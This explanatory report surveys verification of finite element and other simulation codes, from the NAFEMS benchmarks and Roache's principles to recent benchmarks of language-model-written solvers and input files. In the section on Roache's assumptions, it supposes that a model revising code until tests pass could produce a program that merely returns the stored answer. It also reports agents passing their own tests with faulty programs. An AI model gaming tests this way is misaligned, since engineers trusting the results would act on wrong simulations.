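The set also has flaws. The roof has a theoretical displacement of 0.3086, but most elements converge to a slightly smaller value, so MacNeal and Harder graded elements against 0.3024. Their description of a twisted beam didn't fully specify its shape. Eighteen years later, *On "A proposed standard set of problems to test finite element accuracy"* (2003) compared three possible shapes to work out which one they had meant.

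### The NAFEMS benchmarks and their targets

NAFEMS began at Britain's National Engineering Laboratory as the National Agency for Finite Element Methods and Standards, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *NAFEMS Finite Element Benchmarks for MDG Code Verification* (2004). In 1986 it tried to produce the first independent set of standard tests that any finite element program could run. It wanted the tests to be "a little more searching" than developers' published examples, which naturally showed a program at its best, but it avoided freakish problems that would defeat a competent program. The 1990 edition has 27 tests, of which 11 cover linear elasticity, 4 cover heat and 12 cover vibration.

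The target value is normally a stress, temperature or frequency, usually at a single point. NAFEMS took targets from analytical solutions wherever possible, and otherwise from numerical solutions from more than one program. This difference matters in two of the best-known tests.

LE1, the elliptic membrane, is a thin elliptical plate with an elliptical hole. A load of 10 MPa pulls its outer edge outwards, and the target is a stress of 92.7 MPa at the end of the hole's long axis. COMSOL's *Stress Analysis of an Elliptic Membrane* says this value is based on an analytical result and cites the NAFEMS report by Davies, Fenner and Lewis (1993) on how the benchmarks were designed. According to a comment in femorph-solver's *Source code for femorph_solver.validation._problems.nafems_le1*, no closed-form solution exists and the target comes from several codes' converged results. COMSOL's account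 is more credible, partly because the comment also gives the load as 1 MPa, which would produce a stress of only 9.27 MPa in a linear problem.

COMSOL ran LE1 on the two meshes that NAFEMS specifies. The coarse mesh has 6 quadrilaterals or 12 triangles, and the fine mesh has 24 quadrilaterals or 48 triangles. "Linear", "quadratic" and "cubic" describe how the displacement can vary within an element.

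| Element | Coarse mesh (MPa) | Fine mesh (MPa) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear triangle | 33.9 | 54.1 |
| Linear quadrilateral | 71.0 | 85.5 |
| Quadratic triangle | 74.2 | 87.7 |
| Quadratic quadrilateral | 89.0 | 92.7 |
| Cubic quadrilateral | 93.7 | 92.5 |

The same program can be right to three digits or wrong by 63%, depending on the element and the mesh. The linear triangle passes the patch test because it reproduces a uniform strain exactly, but it is the least accurate element here. The quadratic quadrilateral matches the benchmark value partly by luck, since the cubic one, which is more accurate on finer meshes, is off by 0.2%. An engineer cannot tell from a result of 89.0 MPa alone whether an unfamiliar program has a mistake in its code or the mesh is too coarse.

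Refining the mesh would help to decide, but the published target, 92.7 MPa, has only three digits, so COMSOL measured convergence against its own final value, 92.65817 MPa. Comparing results with the target is still necessary to catch a program that converges to a wrong answer, but because the target is rounded, the comparison can only detect errors larger than about 0.05%. COMSOL's value agrees with the target within that limit. ESRD's *The Standard NAFEMS Benchmarks* (2018), a guide to another vendor's program, gives 92.70 and 92.66 MPa on its densest meshes.

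LE10, the thick plate, has the same outline as LE1 but is 0.6 m thick, with a pressure of 1 MPa on its upper face. The target is a compressive stress of 5.38 MPa at the upper edge of the hole. SimScale's *Validation Case* classifies this value as numerical. NAFEMS changed the size and location of the target stress in the second revision and corrected the test again in the third, so a correct program could have failed the original version.

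Published results vary more than for LE1. Feel++'s *NAFEMS LE10 Benchmarck* reports 5.53 MPa from a model with 300,000 unknowns, 2.78% above the target. COMSOL's *Thick Plate Stress Analysis* has 5.72 MPa on a coarse mesh and calls this good agreement. Seamplex's *NAFEMS LE10 thick plate pressure benchmark* refined the mesh step by step, with these results at the target point:

| Nodes | Stress (MPa, compressive) | Downward movement (mm) |
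|---|---|---|
| 349 | 5.360 | 0.0982 |
| 27,421 | 5.406 | 0.1026 |
| 55,573 | 5.395 | 0.1032 |
| 150,877 | 5.382 | 0.1042 |
| 205,441 | 5.379 | 0.1045 |

As the mesh gets finer, the stress rises above the target, then falls below it, and is still falling on the last mesh, while the downward displacement keeps growing. A tester who stopped at 349 nodes would have found a smaller stress error than one who used 27,421.

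The growth probably comes from the support, which holds the plate up only along a line around the middle of its outer face. A line has no area, so in theory the stress there is unlimited. COMSOL notes that the vertical displacements depend strongly on the mesh, but still considers stresses far from the line usable. ESRD calls a line support incompatible with three-dimensional elasticity and holds the whole outer face instead, which gives 5.25 MPa, 2.4% below the target. Feel++'s 5.53 MPa is 2.78% above the target but lies between the results of two established vendors, so the benchmark alone cannot show whether the difference comes from the mesh, the method or a coding mistake.

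A benchmark's target value may also come from slightly different equations than the ones the code solves. LE7 is a thin-walled pressure vessel with a target of 25.86 MPa from shell theory, which simplifies the equations for thin walls. ESRD modelled the wall as a solid and got 25.27 MPa with both 5 and 605 elements. A coding mistake can also produce a difference that, like this 2.3%, does not shrink as the mesh is refined, but ESRD does not report a mistake in either the target or its own result.

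### What vendors' tests measure

In *Verification and Validation Benchmarks*, Oberkampf and Trucano (2007), then at Sandia, rank reference solutions by how far a tester can trust their accuracy. Manufactured solutions come first, followed by analytical solutions, accurate numerical solutions of ordinary differential equations, and accurate numerical solutions of partial differential equations. LE1 would be in the second group and LE10 in the last. For the last group they want results on at least three meshes, an estimate of the remaining error, and strong evidence that no singularity has spoiled the answer, though they would prefer to remove the singularity from the problem. They also require the test problem and the program to use the same modelling assumptions, since otherwise nobody can tell a small modelling difference from a coding error.

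Oberkampf and Trucano praise the NAFEMS set as carefully defined and numerically demanding, but find that it covers a very restricted range of physical phenomena and numerical difficulties. They are harsher about commercial vendors' manuals. Ansys and Abaqus, two widely used programs, had roughly 270 formal verification cases with impressive documentation. But nearly all of these cases were meant mainly to demonstrate "engineering accuracy", meaning results close enough for practical work, and did not carefully measure the numerical error.

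One of these manuals argued that an exact comparison might need infinitely many elements and would be neither practical nor desirable. Oberkampf and Trucano disagree completely. The order-of-accuracy test shows that a few finite meshes are enough to measure how the error shrinks. They also call the usual pass mark arbitrary, whether it is 1%, 0.1% or rounding error. For example, the automatic check in Feel++'s *NAFEMS LE1 Benchmarck* allows an error of 1% and passes a stress of 92.68 MPa, but the text below it reports 94.09 MPa, which the check would reject.

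Vendors have since published more demanding tests. Ansys' *Description of the Benchmark Studies* includes one series for distorted elements and another for successively finer meshes. But in the book on order-of-accuracy testing that NAFEMS commissioned, van den Bos and van der Aa (2026) found that developers rarely carry out and document rigorous code verification. Vendors also run the NAFEMS benchmarks themselves, and NAFEMS urges users in its *Code Verification Archive* to check the results independently.

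Oberkampf and Trucano's other criticism is that a benchmark result probably depends on the skill of the person running the program. In a NAFEMS exercise where analysts modelled the same structural details, their results agreed best on overall stiffness and least on local stress, which is the target in both LE1 and LE10. Dependence on the user is a weakness when testing a solver, because a poor result may be the user's fault. But it is useful when a language model writes the input for an established solver, because LE1, unlike a patch test, requires the language model to set up the right shape, supports, load and mesh.

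It would be wrong to hold generated code to a standard that commercial software does not meet. Oberkampf and Trucano found no extensive, formally documented benchmark sets for the commercial fluid dynamics codes they examined. They cite a study by Abanto and colleagues that ran three unnamed commercial fluid codes on relatively simple verification problems. The codes did badly, which was "shocking to some people" but not to Oberkampf and Trucano. Three programs from two decades ago do not represent the whole industry, but they show that commercial software written by people can also do badly on such problems.

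Ian Symington, technical officer at NAFEMS, once worked for a major vendor of structural simulation software. Its quality system met ISO 9001, but staff still filed a significant number of bug reports each week. A large program has hundreds of elements and analysis procedures, and nobody can test every combination. Symington advises users to test a new feature on simple problems that isolate it, though many may not. In a NAFEMS survey, code verification ranked second among 16 topics by the share of respondents who called it vital to the industry, but most companies had no plans to invest in it.

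### What Roache assumed about the author

Engineers trust programs with these shortcomings partly because of what they believe about the people who write them. In *Verification of Codes and Calculations*, Roache (1998) expects a code's author to define precisely which equations the code solves, and then to demonstrate convincingly that it solves them correctly. This assumes that the author knows which equations are in the code.

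Roache also treats the code as a black box, so the verifier looks only at its inputs and outputs. Reading the source may build confidence, but Roache considers it neither necessary nor sufficient for verification. If tests on successively finer meshes show second-order accuracy, Roache writes, "it would take some strange coding to nullify this test". Roache's only example of such coding is a limit on a parameter's range that the test did not reach.

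Treating a passed benchmark as evidence that code is correct assumes that code which passes without solving the problem is unlikely. The mathematics does not guarantee this, since a program that merely returned the stored answer would also pass. The assumption is reasonable for code written by people, who would rarely write such a program except to deceive. It needs separate evidence for language models, because a model that revises its code until the tests pass might produce such a program without any comparable intention.

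Roache allows for "esoteric" errors even in code written by people. For instance, a programmer may forget to declare that a variable can hold fractions, so the program is correct only when that variable is a whole number. Other errors may appear only when a user combines certain options. Roache therefore doubts that anyone could use such tests to prove a general theorem about the correctness of fluid codes, but thinks the method establishes correctness "beyond a reasonable doubt" for one limited class of codes.

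Another assumption is that developers report their results honestly. Some quality specialists want someone other than the developer to verify a code. Roache finds it ridiculous not to expect developers to do it, and would trust their results if they presented them in full, because "fraud is not usually the issue". Where fraud is the issue, Roache suggests independent reruns, called "confirmation". Another reason for independent reruns is that an honest author who misunderstands the equations may repeat the misunderstanding in the test.

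Roache's claim that verification can be finished applies only to the code. Roache and colleagues list five activities that can introduce errors: writing the code, writing its instructions, setting up a problem, defining and coding a benchmark, and interpreting the results. Verification removes errors in the code and, if thorough, in the instructions. The other three kinds can recur in every new application, so Roache reluctantly concludes that users must keep running benchmarks even with verified codes.

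### What "certification" adds

Roache is less sure what it means to certify a code and defers to others for a definition, but is inclined to include verification by someone other than the code's authors, documentation and other quality checks, and validation over the range of conditions that a particular project needs. Certification could also require reading the source code, which Roache leaves out of verification. In this sense, certification involves much more than passing a benchmark, and it applies to a code used for a stated purpose.

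ASME's guide for computational solid mechanics, V&V 10, describes something close to this but calls it validation. Oberkampf and Trucano report that ASME defines validation as determining how accurately a model represents the real world "from the perspective of the intended uses of the model". As they read the guide, this involves comparing the model with experiments, extending it to the conditions of its intended use, and deciding whether its estimated accuracy there is sufficient. The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics counts only the comparison with experiments as validation, so a model could be validated in its sense but not in ASME's on the same evidence.

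A nuclear regulator may give weight to a passed benchmark, but it matters who chose the benchmark. MacNeal and Harder noted in 1985 that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission required validation of structural analysis programs but relied on problems that the developers supplied. Oberkampf and Trucano observe that reactor safety specialists put great effort into comparisons with experiments, including a series of international standard problems that began in 1977, and much less into code verification benchmarks.

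The reactor safety field also contributed to software quality engineering, the procedures that keep a program reliable and its results repeatable. These include identifying each version, controlling changes to it, and specifying the hardware, compiler and libraries it uses. Roache considers version control an important and nagging concern but excludes it from verification. Version control is more important for generated code, because each new request may produce a different program.

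## How AI-written simulation code scores on mechanics tests

Mohammadzadeh and colleagues released the first version of FEM-Bench in December 2025. Its 33 tasks are at the level of a first graduate course in finite elements. One of the harder tasks is to find the load at which a frame buckles, which requires a linear analysis, a second stiffness matrix to account for the internal forces, and solving an eigenvalue problem. The best model at the time, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, solved 30 of the tasks at least once in five attempts and 26 in all five, which left little room to measure better models.

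In November 2026, Hamdi and colleagues published an extension with 17 harder tasks and tested 15 models on it. The tasks cover metals that deform permanently, rubber-like materials, interfaces that pull apart, bending plates and vibrating structures. Each prompt gives the name and inputs of a Python function and describes in detail what it should compute. For a vibrating solid, for example, the prompt specifies the element type, the time-stepping method, how to build the mass matrix and the order of the numbers in the output. Some prompts also supply helper functions for parts of the calculation.

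### Matching a reference implementation

In the single-pass trials, each model wrote every function five times without running any code. Hamdi and colleagues then ran the functions on a fixed set of inputs and compared the outputs with those of a reference implementation, which they take as correct. A function passes only if it agrees with the reference on every input.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 did best, passing 87.1% of its trials. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon both reached 82.4%, and the weakest model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, reached 32.9%. Every task was solved at least once, but no model solved every task in every trial.

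The hardest task concerns the Specht element, a triangle for modelling thin plates. Models have to provide only the element's shape functions, which are the formulas that describe how displacement varies inside it, and their first and second derivatives. The 15 models passed 4 of 75 trials in total, with two passes each from Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon.

A related task asks for a complete plate analysis with the same element. It comes in three versions, and its difficulty depends heavily on how much of the code the model has to write. The models passed in 73 of 75 trials when the prompt supplied all five helper functions, in 53 when it supplied only the shape functions, and in 6 when it supplied no helpers. So most of these models can build a plate solver around the right element formulas but rarely produce those formulas themselves.

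Comparison with another program is a stricter test here than comparison with an exact solution, although Knupp and Ober rate it as only a medium criterion. The prompt fixes the mesh and the element, so a correct function has the same discretisation error as the reference, and the two outputs should agree almost exactly. In the sine example, discretisation error on a coarse mesh mostly hid the 1% mistake in the load when the output was compared with the exact solution. Compared with the output of a correct program on the same mesh, the faulty output would be 1% too large everywhere.

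This kind of scoring depends on the reference being right, because a mistake in the reference makes correct functions fail and lets functions with the same mistake pass. It also depends on the choice of inputs. At least one vibration task includes a mesh of distorted elements, the kind of test that MacNeal and Harder recommended, and some solvers that worked on a cube failed on it.

A correct function might also fail because it follows a different convention from the reference. GPT-6 Astra failed the Specht shape-function task in all five trials but solved the whole plate problem without helpers in three of five. This may be chance, or Astra's shape functions may have differed from the reference in a way that did not affect the plate's displacements.

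The larger practical limit is that an engineer with a new problem has no reference implementation, and would have little need to ask a model for code if one existed.

### What changes when the model can run its code

Hamdi and colleagues also tested six of the models as coding agents in two setups. Their own SimpleAgent can only run Python and submit. OpenHands, an open-source framework, also lets the model edit files, use a command line, browse the web and delegate work to other agents.

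Six models and 17 tasks make 102 combinations. With SimpleAgent, the number of successes in five trials rose from the single-pass result in 41 combinations, including 10 where the model had never succeeded in a single pass, and fell in 12. With OpenHands, it rose in 31 and fell in 18. Some of these changes are probably noise. A model with a true success rate of 80% on a task would succeed in all five trials only about a third of the time, so it could easily score 5 in one setup and 4 in the other.

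Other changes are too large for that. DeepSeek V4 Flash never solved a one-dimensional vibration problem in a single pass but solved it in all five trials with SimpleAgent. The model's overall score rose from 32.9% to 65.9%. Claude Opus 5 failed the Specht task five times without SimpleAgent, then solved it twice with it.

Some results were also much worse with OpenHands than in a single pass. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, solved one of the interface problems in all five single-pass trials, but with OpenHands it used up its budget of two million tokens every time and submitted nothing. This kind of failure is at least obvious to the user. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model, went from five successes to none on a three-dimensional vibration problem with OpenHands, even though it finished and submitted a program each time. In many such cases, the agents had run their own tests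 and passed them.

The extra tools in OpenHands did not clearly help. OpenHands ran out of tokens or time in 83 of 510 trials, compared with 9 of 510 for SimpleAgent. With Opus 5, all 85 trials cost $74.15 in OpenHands and $38.54 in SimpleAgent, and the success rates were nearly the same. The two setups have different prompts, tools and submission rules, so the comparison does not show which of these caused the differences in results.

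### One success in three, or three in three

A success rate per trial leaves out whether a model fails on the same tasks each time or on different ones. Pass@3 and Pass^3, the probabilities that at least one of three attempts is correct and that all three are, help to separate these cases. For a task with $c$ successes in five trials, Hamdi and colleagues estimate them by counting the ten possible groups of three trials:

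$$\text{Pass@3}=1-\frac{1}{10}\binom{5-c}{3},\qquad \text{Pass}^3=\frac{1}{10}\binom{c}{3}.$$

| Successes in five trials | Pass@3 | Pass^3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 60% | 0% |
| 2 | 90% | 0% |
| 3 | 100% | 10% |
| 4 | 100% | 40% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

Even a single failure in five lowers Pass^3 to 40%.

Claude Opus 5 with SimpleAgent has a Pass@3 of 96.5% and a Pass^3 of 77.1%, averaged over the 17 tasks. The gap comes from four tasks that the agent solved in only three, two, two and one of the five trials. It solved the other 13 in every trial. The four tasks add 3.4 to the Pass@3 total, for an average of $(13+1+0.9+0.9+0.6)/17$, but only 0.1 to the Pass^3 total, for an average of $(13+0.1)/17$.

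On this evidence, Opus 5 is reliable on 13 tasks and unreliable on four, so the 77.1% does not mean that every task has about a three-in-four chance of being solved three times in a row. It is hard for an engineer to know which group a new task belongs to.

| Model and setup | Single trial | Pass@3 | Pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, single-pass | 87.1% | 93.5% | 79.4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, single-pass | 82.4% | 95.9% | 71.2% |
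| Claude Opus 5, single-pass | 78.8% | 90.6% | 65.9% |
| Claude Opus 5, SimpleAgent | 85.9% | 96.5% | 77.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenHands | 84.7% | 91.2% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, single-pass | 54.1% | 70.6% | 38.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, SimpleAgent | 57.6% | 80.6% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, single-pass | 32.9% | 49.4% | 14.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, SimpleAgent | 65.9% | 80.0% | 53.5% |

Running code made Luna more likely to succeed at least once, but no more consistent. Fable 5.1 in a single pass was slightly more consistent than any of the six models with either setup, though Hamdi and colleagues did not test it alone as an agent. Only a pair of agents, one writing the code and the other testing it, was more consistent, with a Pass^3 of up to 88.8%.

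### Hundreds of equations and three libraries

The FEM-Bench tasks specify the numerical method, but *PDEAgent-Bench* (2026) leaves that choice to the model. Its 645 problems come from 11 families of differential equations, including heat flow, elasticity, waves and fluid flow. For each problem, the model receives the equation, the shape of the region, the boundary data and a grid of points at which to report the solution. It must choose a mesh, an element and a solver, then write a program using one of three finite element libraries: DOLFINx (part of the FEniCS project), Firedrake or deal.II. Only DOLFINx covers all 645 problems.

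Most of the problems use manufactured solutions. The developers chose a formula for the solution, derived the source term from it and kept the formula out of the prompt. Where they had no formula, they computed a reference solution on a finer mesh with stricter solver settings. A generated program must pass three checks in turn. It must run and return output in the right format, its error must be at most ten times that of a baseline solver, and it must take at most three times as long as the baseline.

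In a single attempt, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 54.1% of the problems with DOLFINx, ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 at 47.8% and GPT-5.4 at 46.0%. The best score was 45.9% with Firedrake and 32.3% with deal.II, which requires C++ instead of Python. Elasticity problems were among the easier ones with DOLFINx, and two models passed 66.7% of them. Problems using the Stokes equations for slow, viscous flow were among the hardest, and no model passed more than 34.4% of them.

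These models are older than most that Hamdi and colleagues tested, but Gemini 3.1 Pro appears in both studies. It passed 80.0% of its single-pass trials on the FEM-Bench extension. Its lower score here may reflect the freedom to choose a bad method, the need to know a particular library and the time limit. When the developers gave the model a working program skeleton and asked it to fill in the mathematics, its DOLFINx score rose only from 54.1% to 56.3%, so unfamiliarity with the library explains little of the difference.

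For most models, the most common failure was a program that did not run. This is inconvenient but safe, since it leaves no results to use. With Firedrake, however, Gemini 3.1 Pro's programs ran and returned a properly formatted answer with too large an error in 40.2% of cases, and passed in only 32.4%. Without a reference solution, an engineer might not notice such an error.

When GPT-5.4 could submit up to three programs and got feedback on what had gone wrong after each, its score rose from 46.0% to 59.8% with DOLFINx and from 19.2% to 26.8% with deal.II. The feedback never included the reference solution, but it could include the stage at which a program had failed. Any engineer can see error messages, but finding out that an answer is too inaccurate requires knowing the right answer.

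Whether the accuracy check catches a given mistake depends on how accurate the baseline is. The check accepts errors up to ten times the baseline error, to allow for reasonable differences in method and mesh. In the sine example, a baseline with $h=1/16$ has an error of 0.32%, so the limit is 3.2%. The program with a load 1% too large has an error of 1.3% on that mesh and passes. A baseline with $h=1/32$ lowers the limit to 0.8%, and the faulty program then fails on every mesh because its error never falls below 1%.

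The developers tried error limits from 2 to 100 times the baseline error and found that the three best models kept the same ranking. This supports comparisons between models, but doesn't show that an individual program is correct. In their results, some programs passed with poor solutions. For example, CodePDE, an agent built on GPT-5.4, had an average $R^2$ of only 0.739 on the deal.II problems it passed, where 1 is a perfect fit.

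A program can also make up for a poor method by using a very fine mesh, as long as it stays within the time limit. DeepSeek V3.2 passed very few of the steady-state problems, and on those it used about 173,000 unknowns on average, compared with 32,000 for GPT-5.4. The benchmark's developers suspect that it relied on brute force. An order-of-accuracy test would distinguish an inefficient first-order program from a good second-order one, but the evaluator has no obvious way to run that test here, because the program picks its own mesh and returns values on a fixed grid. The developers describe a pass as benchmark performance, not "engineering qualification".

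### Convergence without a rate

*CFDLLMBench* (Somasekharan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a convergence test. One part of the benchmark tests AI-written Python programs for 24 fluid dynamics problems, from simple diffusion to flow past a cylinder. A program passes if it runs, its error is small enough, and the error falls when the tester refines the mesh and the time step.

The last condition ignores how fast the error falls, so the sine program with the faulty load would meet it.

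The accuracy condition does not make up for this. It divides the sum of the squared errors by the sum of the squared reference values and accepts anything up to 10%. Because of the squaring, a solution that is 30% too large everywhere scores 9% and passes. Somasekharan and colleagues justify the limit by an engineering rule of thumb, but they treat the squared measure and the ordinary relative error as interchangeable.

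If the sine program made the load 25% too large, its relative errors on meshes with $h=1/8$, $1/16$ and $1/32$ would be 26.6%, 25.4% and 25.1%. The squared measure would be 7.1%, 6.5% and 6.3%. Because these values are below the limit and fall as the mesh is refined, the program would get full marks even though it converges to an answer with a 25% error.

Few of the accepted solutions can have been that bad. When Somasekharan and colleagues tightened the limit to 1%, which corresponds to a relative error of 10%, the success rate in their sensitivity analysis fell only from 33.6% to 26.4%. The loose limit therefore probably did not change the scores much, but it does make a pass weaker evidence about any one program.

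The best models passed about 14% of the 24 problems, although most commercial models wrote programs that ran in over 60% of cases. The models tested, which include GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5, all date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence of how current models would perform. Somasekharan and colleagues believe a trained graduate student could solve these problems reliably, but they did not test any students.

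In another part of the benchmark, agents write input files for OpenFOAM, an established fluid dynamics program. These cases can pass without meeting the convergence condition. With the best agent, 83.6% of the basic cases ran, but only 33.6% also met the accuracy limit.

### Manufactured solutions on a single mesh

The ten problems in *MOOSEnger* are the most direct use of the method of manufactured solutions to test a model's work. The MOOSE input files were written by Google's Gemma 4 31B, which is small enough for an organisation to run on its own computers. It used an agent framework that searches MOOSE's documentation, checks the file, runs it and returns any errors to the model. On a separate set of 200 requests, Gemma produced no files that ran when it worked alone, and 153 when it used the framework.

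The ten prompts give the model the equation, the material constants, the exact solution, the source term, the boundary and initial conditions, and the lines of the input file that measure the error. The model only has to choose the mesh and the elements and translate the mathematics into MOOSE's objects. A second language model judged that all ten files represented the requested problem, and eight of them ran with an error below the limit.

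Both failures stopped with an error, so neither was silent. The file that gave function names where MOOSE expected numbers was for a fluid flow problem. The other was for a diffusion problem that prescribes only the slope of the solution at the boundary. Adding any constant to a solution of such a problem gives another solution, so the prompt also fixed the average value at 2. The file included this condition but set it up incorrectly, and the solver stopped after 50 iterations without converging. The judge had passed both files because it assessed whether they expressed the right problem, not whether they would work.

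For the eight files that ran, the limit was an absolute error of 0.1, measured as the square root of the integral of the squared error over a unit square. In the simplest case, the exact solution is $\sin(\pi x)\sin(\pi y)$, which measures 0.5 in the same way. A load 15% too large would add an error of only 0.075, so the file would pass.

The errors were much smaller than the limit, which makes the results stronger evidence than a pass alone would be. The simplest case had an error of 0.00016, about 0.03% of the size of the solution. A 1% mistake in the load would have produced an error about thirty times as large. But two of the time-dependent cases had errors of 0.017 and 0.023, more than a hundred times the error in the simplest case. Either large time steps or a mistake in the file could explain this, and it is impossible to tell which from results at only one resolution per problem.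 The developers acknowledge that this is not a formal mesh-convergence study and plan to add one.

For input files, such a study would mainly test what the model wrote, since MOOSE's developers test the solver. The file already contains the exact solution and the error measure, so the extra work would be running it on two or three finer meshes with smaller time steps.

### Who measures the order of accuracy

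None of these four benchmarks requires a program to converge at the theoretical rate. The table shows how the sine program with a load 1% too large would fare under each benchmark's rule, if someone adapted the problem to that benchmark.

| Scoring rule | Source of the right answer | Resolutions compared | Load 1% too large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamdi and colleagues | Reference implementation on the same mesh | One | Should fail |
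| *PDEAgent-Bench* | Formula or fine-mesh solution | One | Depends on the baseline |
| Somasekharan and colleagues | Formula or an expert's program | More than one, any decrease accepted | Passes |
| *MOOSEnger* | Formula | One | Passes |
| Order-of-accuracy test | Formula | Two or more, at the predicted rate | Fails |

*PDE-SHARP* (2025) comes closest to an order-of-accuracy test of generated solvers. It describes a system that writes and improves programs for solving differential equations. The developers run each generated solver on grids with spacing $h$, $h/2$ and $h/4$ and calculate the observed order from the errors, as Roy does. They report that most solvers written by language models converge at first order, and a few at higher orders.

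This finding is hard to interpret because first-order methods are legitimate, and a model may use one because it is simple and stable. But a second-order program with a mistake can look the same, because the developers average the order over the grids. For the sine program with the faulty load, the observed orders on the first three meshes were 1.46 and 0.80. Their average is 1.13, which looks like the result of a working first-order method. The separate values reveal the problem, since the order is falling when it should be leveling off. A proper test would also compare the observed order with the formal order of the method each program is supposed to implement.

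*PDE-Agents* includes a test that meets the classical standard. On five meshes, from 8 to 128 elements per side, the error in two heat problems fell at rates of 2.04 and 2.00, and the theoretical rate is 2. In a third problem, the exact solution is a straight line, which the elements can represent exactly, and the error was about $10^{-9}$ on every mesh. The developers measured the error throughout each element and not only at the nodes, where the straight-line solution would have looked exact in any case. However, people wrote this solver, so the test provides no evidence about model-written code.

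An agent can also carry out the classical procedure itself. *Large language models for partial differential equation workflows* (Wan, Zhang and Sun, 2026), a review of the field, describes an agent that adapts a worked example into a solver for a new equation. The agent writes code to derive manufactured solutions and their source terms, then uses software tools to run convergence studies. This is close to what Roache would ask of a code's author. But the same agent writes both the solver and the test, so if it misreads the equation, the error could enter both.

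Hamdi and colleagues list convergence studies and checks against known solutions as future work for FEM-Bench. Both would be fairly easy to add for the tasks that ask for a complete analysis, because those functions take the mesh as an input. A tester could call the same function with progressively finer meshes and compare the results with a manufactured solution, if the function accepts a suitable load. This would also test the reference implementation, which the current scoring treats as correct.

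Until someone does this, the scores show only how often a model's output is close enough to a known answer at the resolution tested. They do not show that the error would keep shrinking on a finer mesh, or that the program's method is as accurate as the one the engineer requested. This matters most when an engineer develops a program on a small mesh and then runs it on a much finer one to reach 0.1% accuracy, because a mistake like the faulty load would still leave the result 1% off.

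## Correct solutions of the wrong equations

A solver can pass every test described so far and still give an engineer the wrong answer, because each test has its own problem and does not run the file that a language model wrote for the engineer. If that file describes the wrong problem, a well-verified solver will accurately solve the problem as written.

Song and colleagues demonstrate this with a substance spreading through a rectangular region, 7 units by 4, with a round hole in the middle. The concentration $c$ obeys

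$$\frac{\partial c}{\partial t}-\nabla\cdot(D\nabla c)=s,$$

where $D$ measures how easily the substance spreads at each point and $s$ is the rate at which a source adds it or a sink removes it. Nothing passes through the wall of the hole, and the concentration at the start is known. Song and colleagues ran five input files, each with one mistake:

- The wall of the hole absorbs the substance instead of blocking it.
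- The source term $s$ is missing.
- $D$ has the same value everywhere, although it should vary.
- The file asks for the steady state instead of the change over time.
- The concentration starts from the wrong values.

All five runs converged and produced a plausible picture. Refining the mesh would not expose any of the mistakes, since each result would only approach the exact solution of its own wrong problem. When the load is spread evenly along the bar, the tip moves by the same wrong distance on every mesh, so an engineer who compares meshes will estimate the numerical error in that distance as zero.

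A tester could catch more errors by adding a manufactured source term to the engineer's own file. If the tester derives that source from the requested equation, a file with a uniform $D$ or no time derivative will fail the test. But a missing source, a wrong wall condition or a wrong starting value would go undetected, because the manufactured problem replaces all three. The tester also needs a correct statement of the requested equation, which a model that has misread the request will not supply.

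### Reading the equations off the input file

To find out how often models make such mistakes, Song and colleagues had to compare the equations in a file with those in a request. They could do this with MOOSE because its input file lists the weak form term by term. Each kernel object adds one integral over the body, and each boundary-condition object adds an integral over the boundary or fixes a value there. The file for the bar would contain one diffusion kernel with the coefficient $EA$, one source kernel with the load $cx$, and one condition that sets $u=0$ at the wall. The free end needs no entry because the force there is zero unless the file specifies one.

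The verifier that Song and colleagues built is an ordinary program. It doesn't run the solver or consult a language model, and it works in four steps:

1. Look up each object in a table that gives its mathematical term, and find its coefficient, following any reference to material data.
2. Put the terms into a standard form. Two diffusion kernels with coefficients of 0.4 and 0.6, for example, become one with a coefficient of 1.
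3. Pair each term and condition with its counterpart in a reference, such as an expert's file that has gone through the same steps.
4. Mark each item as satisfied, violated or unresolved. Numbers must agree to one part in a million.

An item is unresolved if the verifier cannot read it or cannot decide whether two formulas are equal. The evenly spread load would probably be unresolved, because the verifier would have to compare a number with a formula. The file would still not pass, and an engineer would know which line to look at.

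Song and colleagues audited the verifier by altering 220 expert-written files. Some changes did not affect the physics, such as renaming a variable or splitting one term into two. The verifier's verdict stayed the same after all 962 of these, whereas a direct comparison of objects and parameters would have raised 742 false alarms. Another 1,313 changes did alter the physics, such as doubling a coefficient, deleting a term or reversing the sign of a reaction. The verifier flagged 1,286 of them and accepted none. Of the remaining 27, nine were unresolved and 18 left no equation to read.

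The verifier reads the reference and the altered file with the same table, so if the table described an object wrongly, both readings would share the error and the audit could miss it. To guard against this, Song and colleagues also ran a sample of the altered files in MOOSE. All 77 harmless rewrites left the solution unchanged, and 75 of the 80 harmful changes that allowed a comparison altered it.

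### How often models write the wrong problem

The 220 files are the references for *MooseBench*, a set of simulation requests that Song and colleagues published with the verifier. Nearly half of the requests are about heat conduction, and the rest cover elasticity, plasticity, flow through porous materials and the evolution of material phases. Each request describes the physics, geometry, material data and conditions in engineering language, without naming any MOOSE objects.

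Three models, including GPT-5.4, wrote one file per request in a single pass. Five OpenAI models, again including GPT-5.4, then did the same after writing down the specification they had read from the request.

| Model | Files that ran, of 220 | Every check satisfied | Unresolved items only | Confirmed violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 145 | 59 | 27 | 59 (41%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 112 | 33 | 13 | 66 (59%) |
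| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 91 | 30 | 6 | 55 (60%) |
| GPT-5.4, specification first | 132 | 39 | 18 | 75 (57%) |
| GPT-5.4 mini, specification first | 78 | 17 | 9 | 52 (67%) |
| GPT-6 Luna, specification first | 110 | 29 | 8 | 73 (66%) |
| GPT-6 Sol, specification first | 143 | 37 | 9 | 97 (68%) |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, specification first | 133 | 75 | 18 | 40 (30%) |

In the single-pass trials, 41–60% of the files that ran violated the expert reference. "Ran" roughly means MOOSE accepted the file and began to solve it. Of the files that ran to the end, 39–56% violated the reference. Wrong coefficients were the most common violation, in 104 of the 180 violating files, followed by wrong boundary conditions in 83. Only seven files were wrong solely in the size of the region or the length of time simulated.

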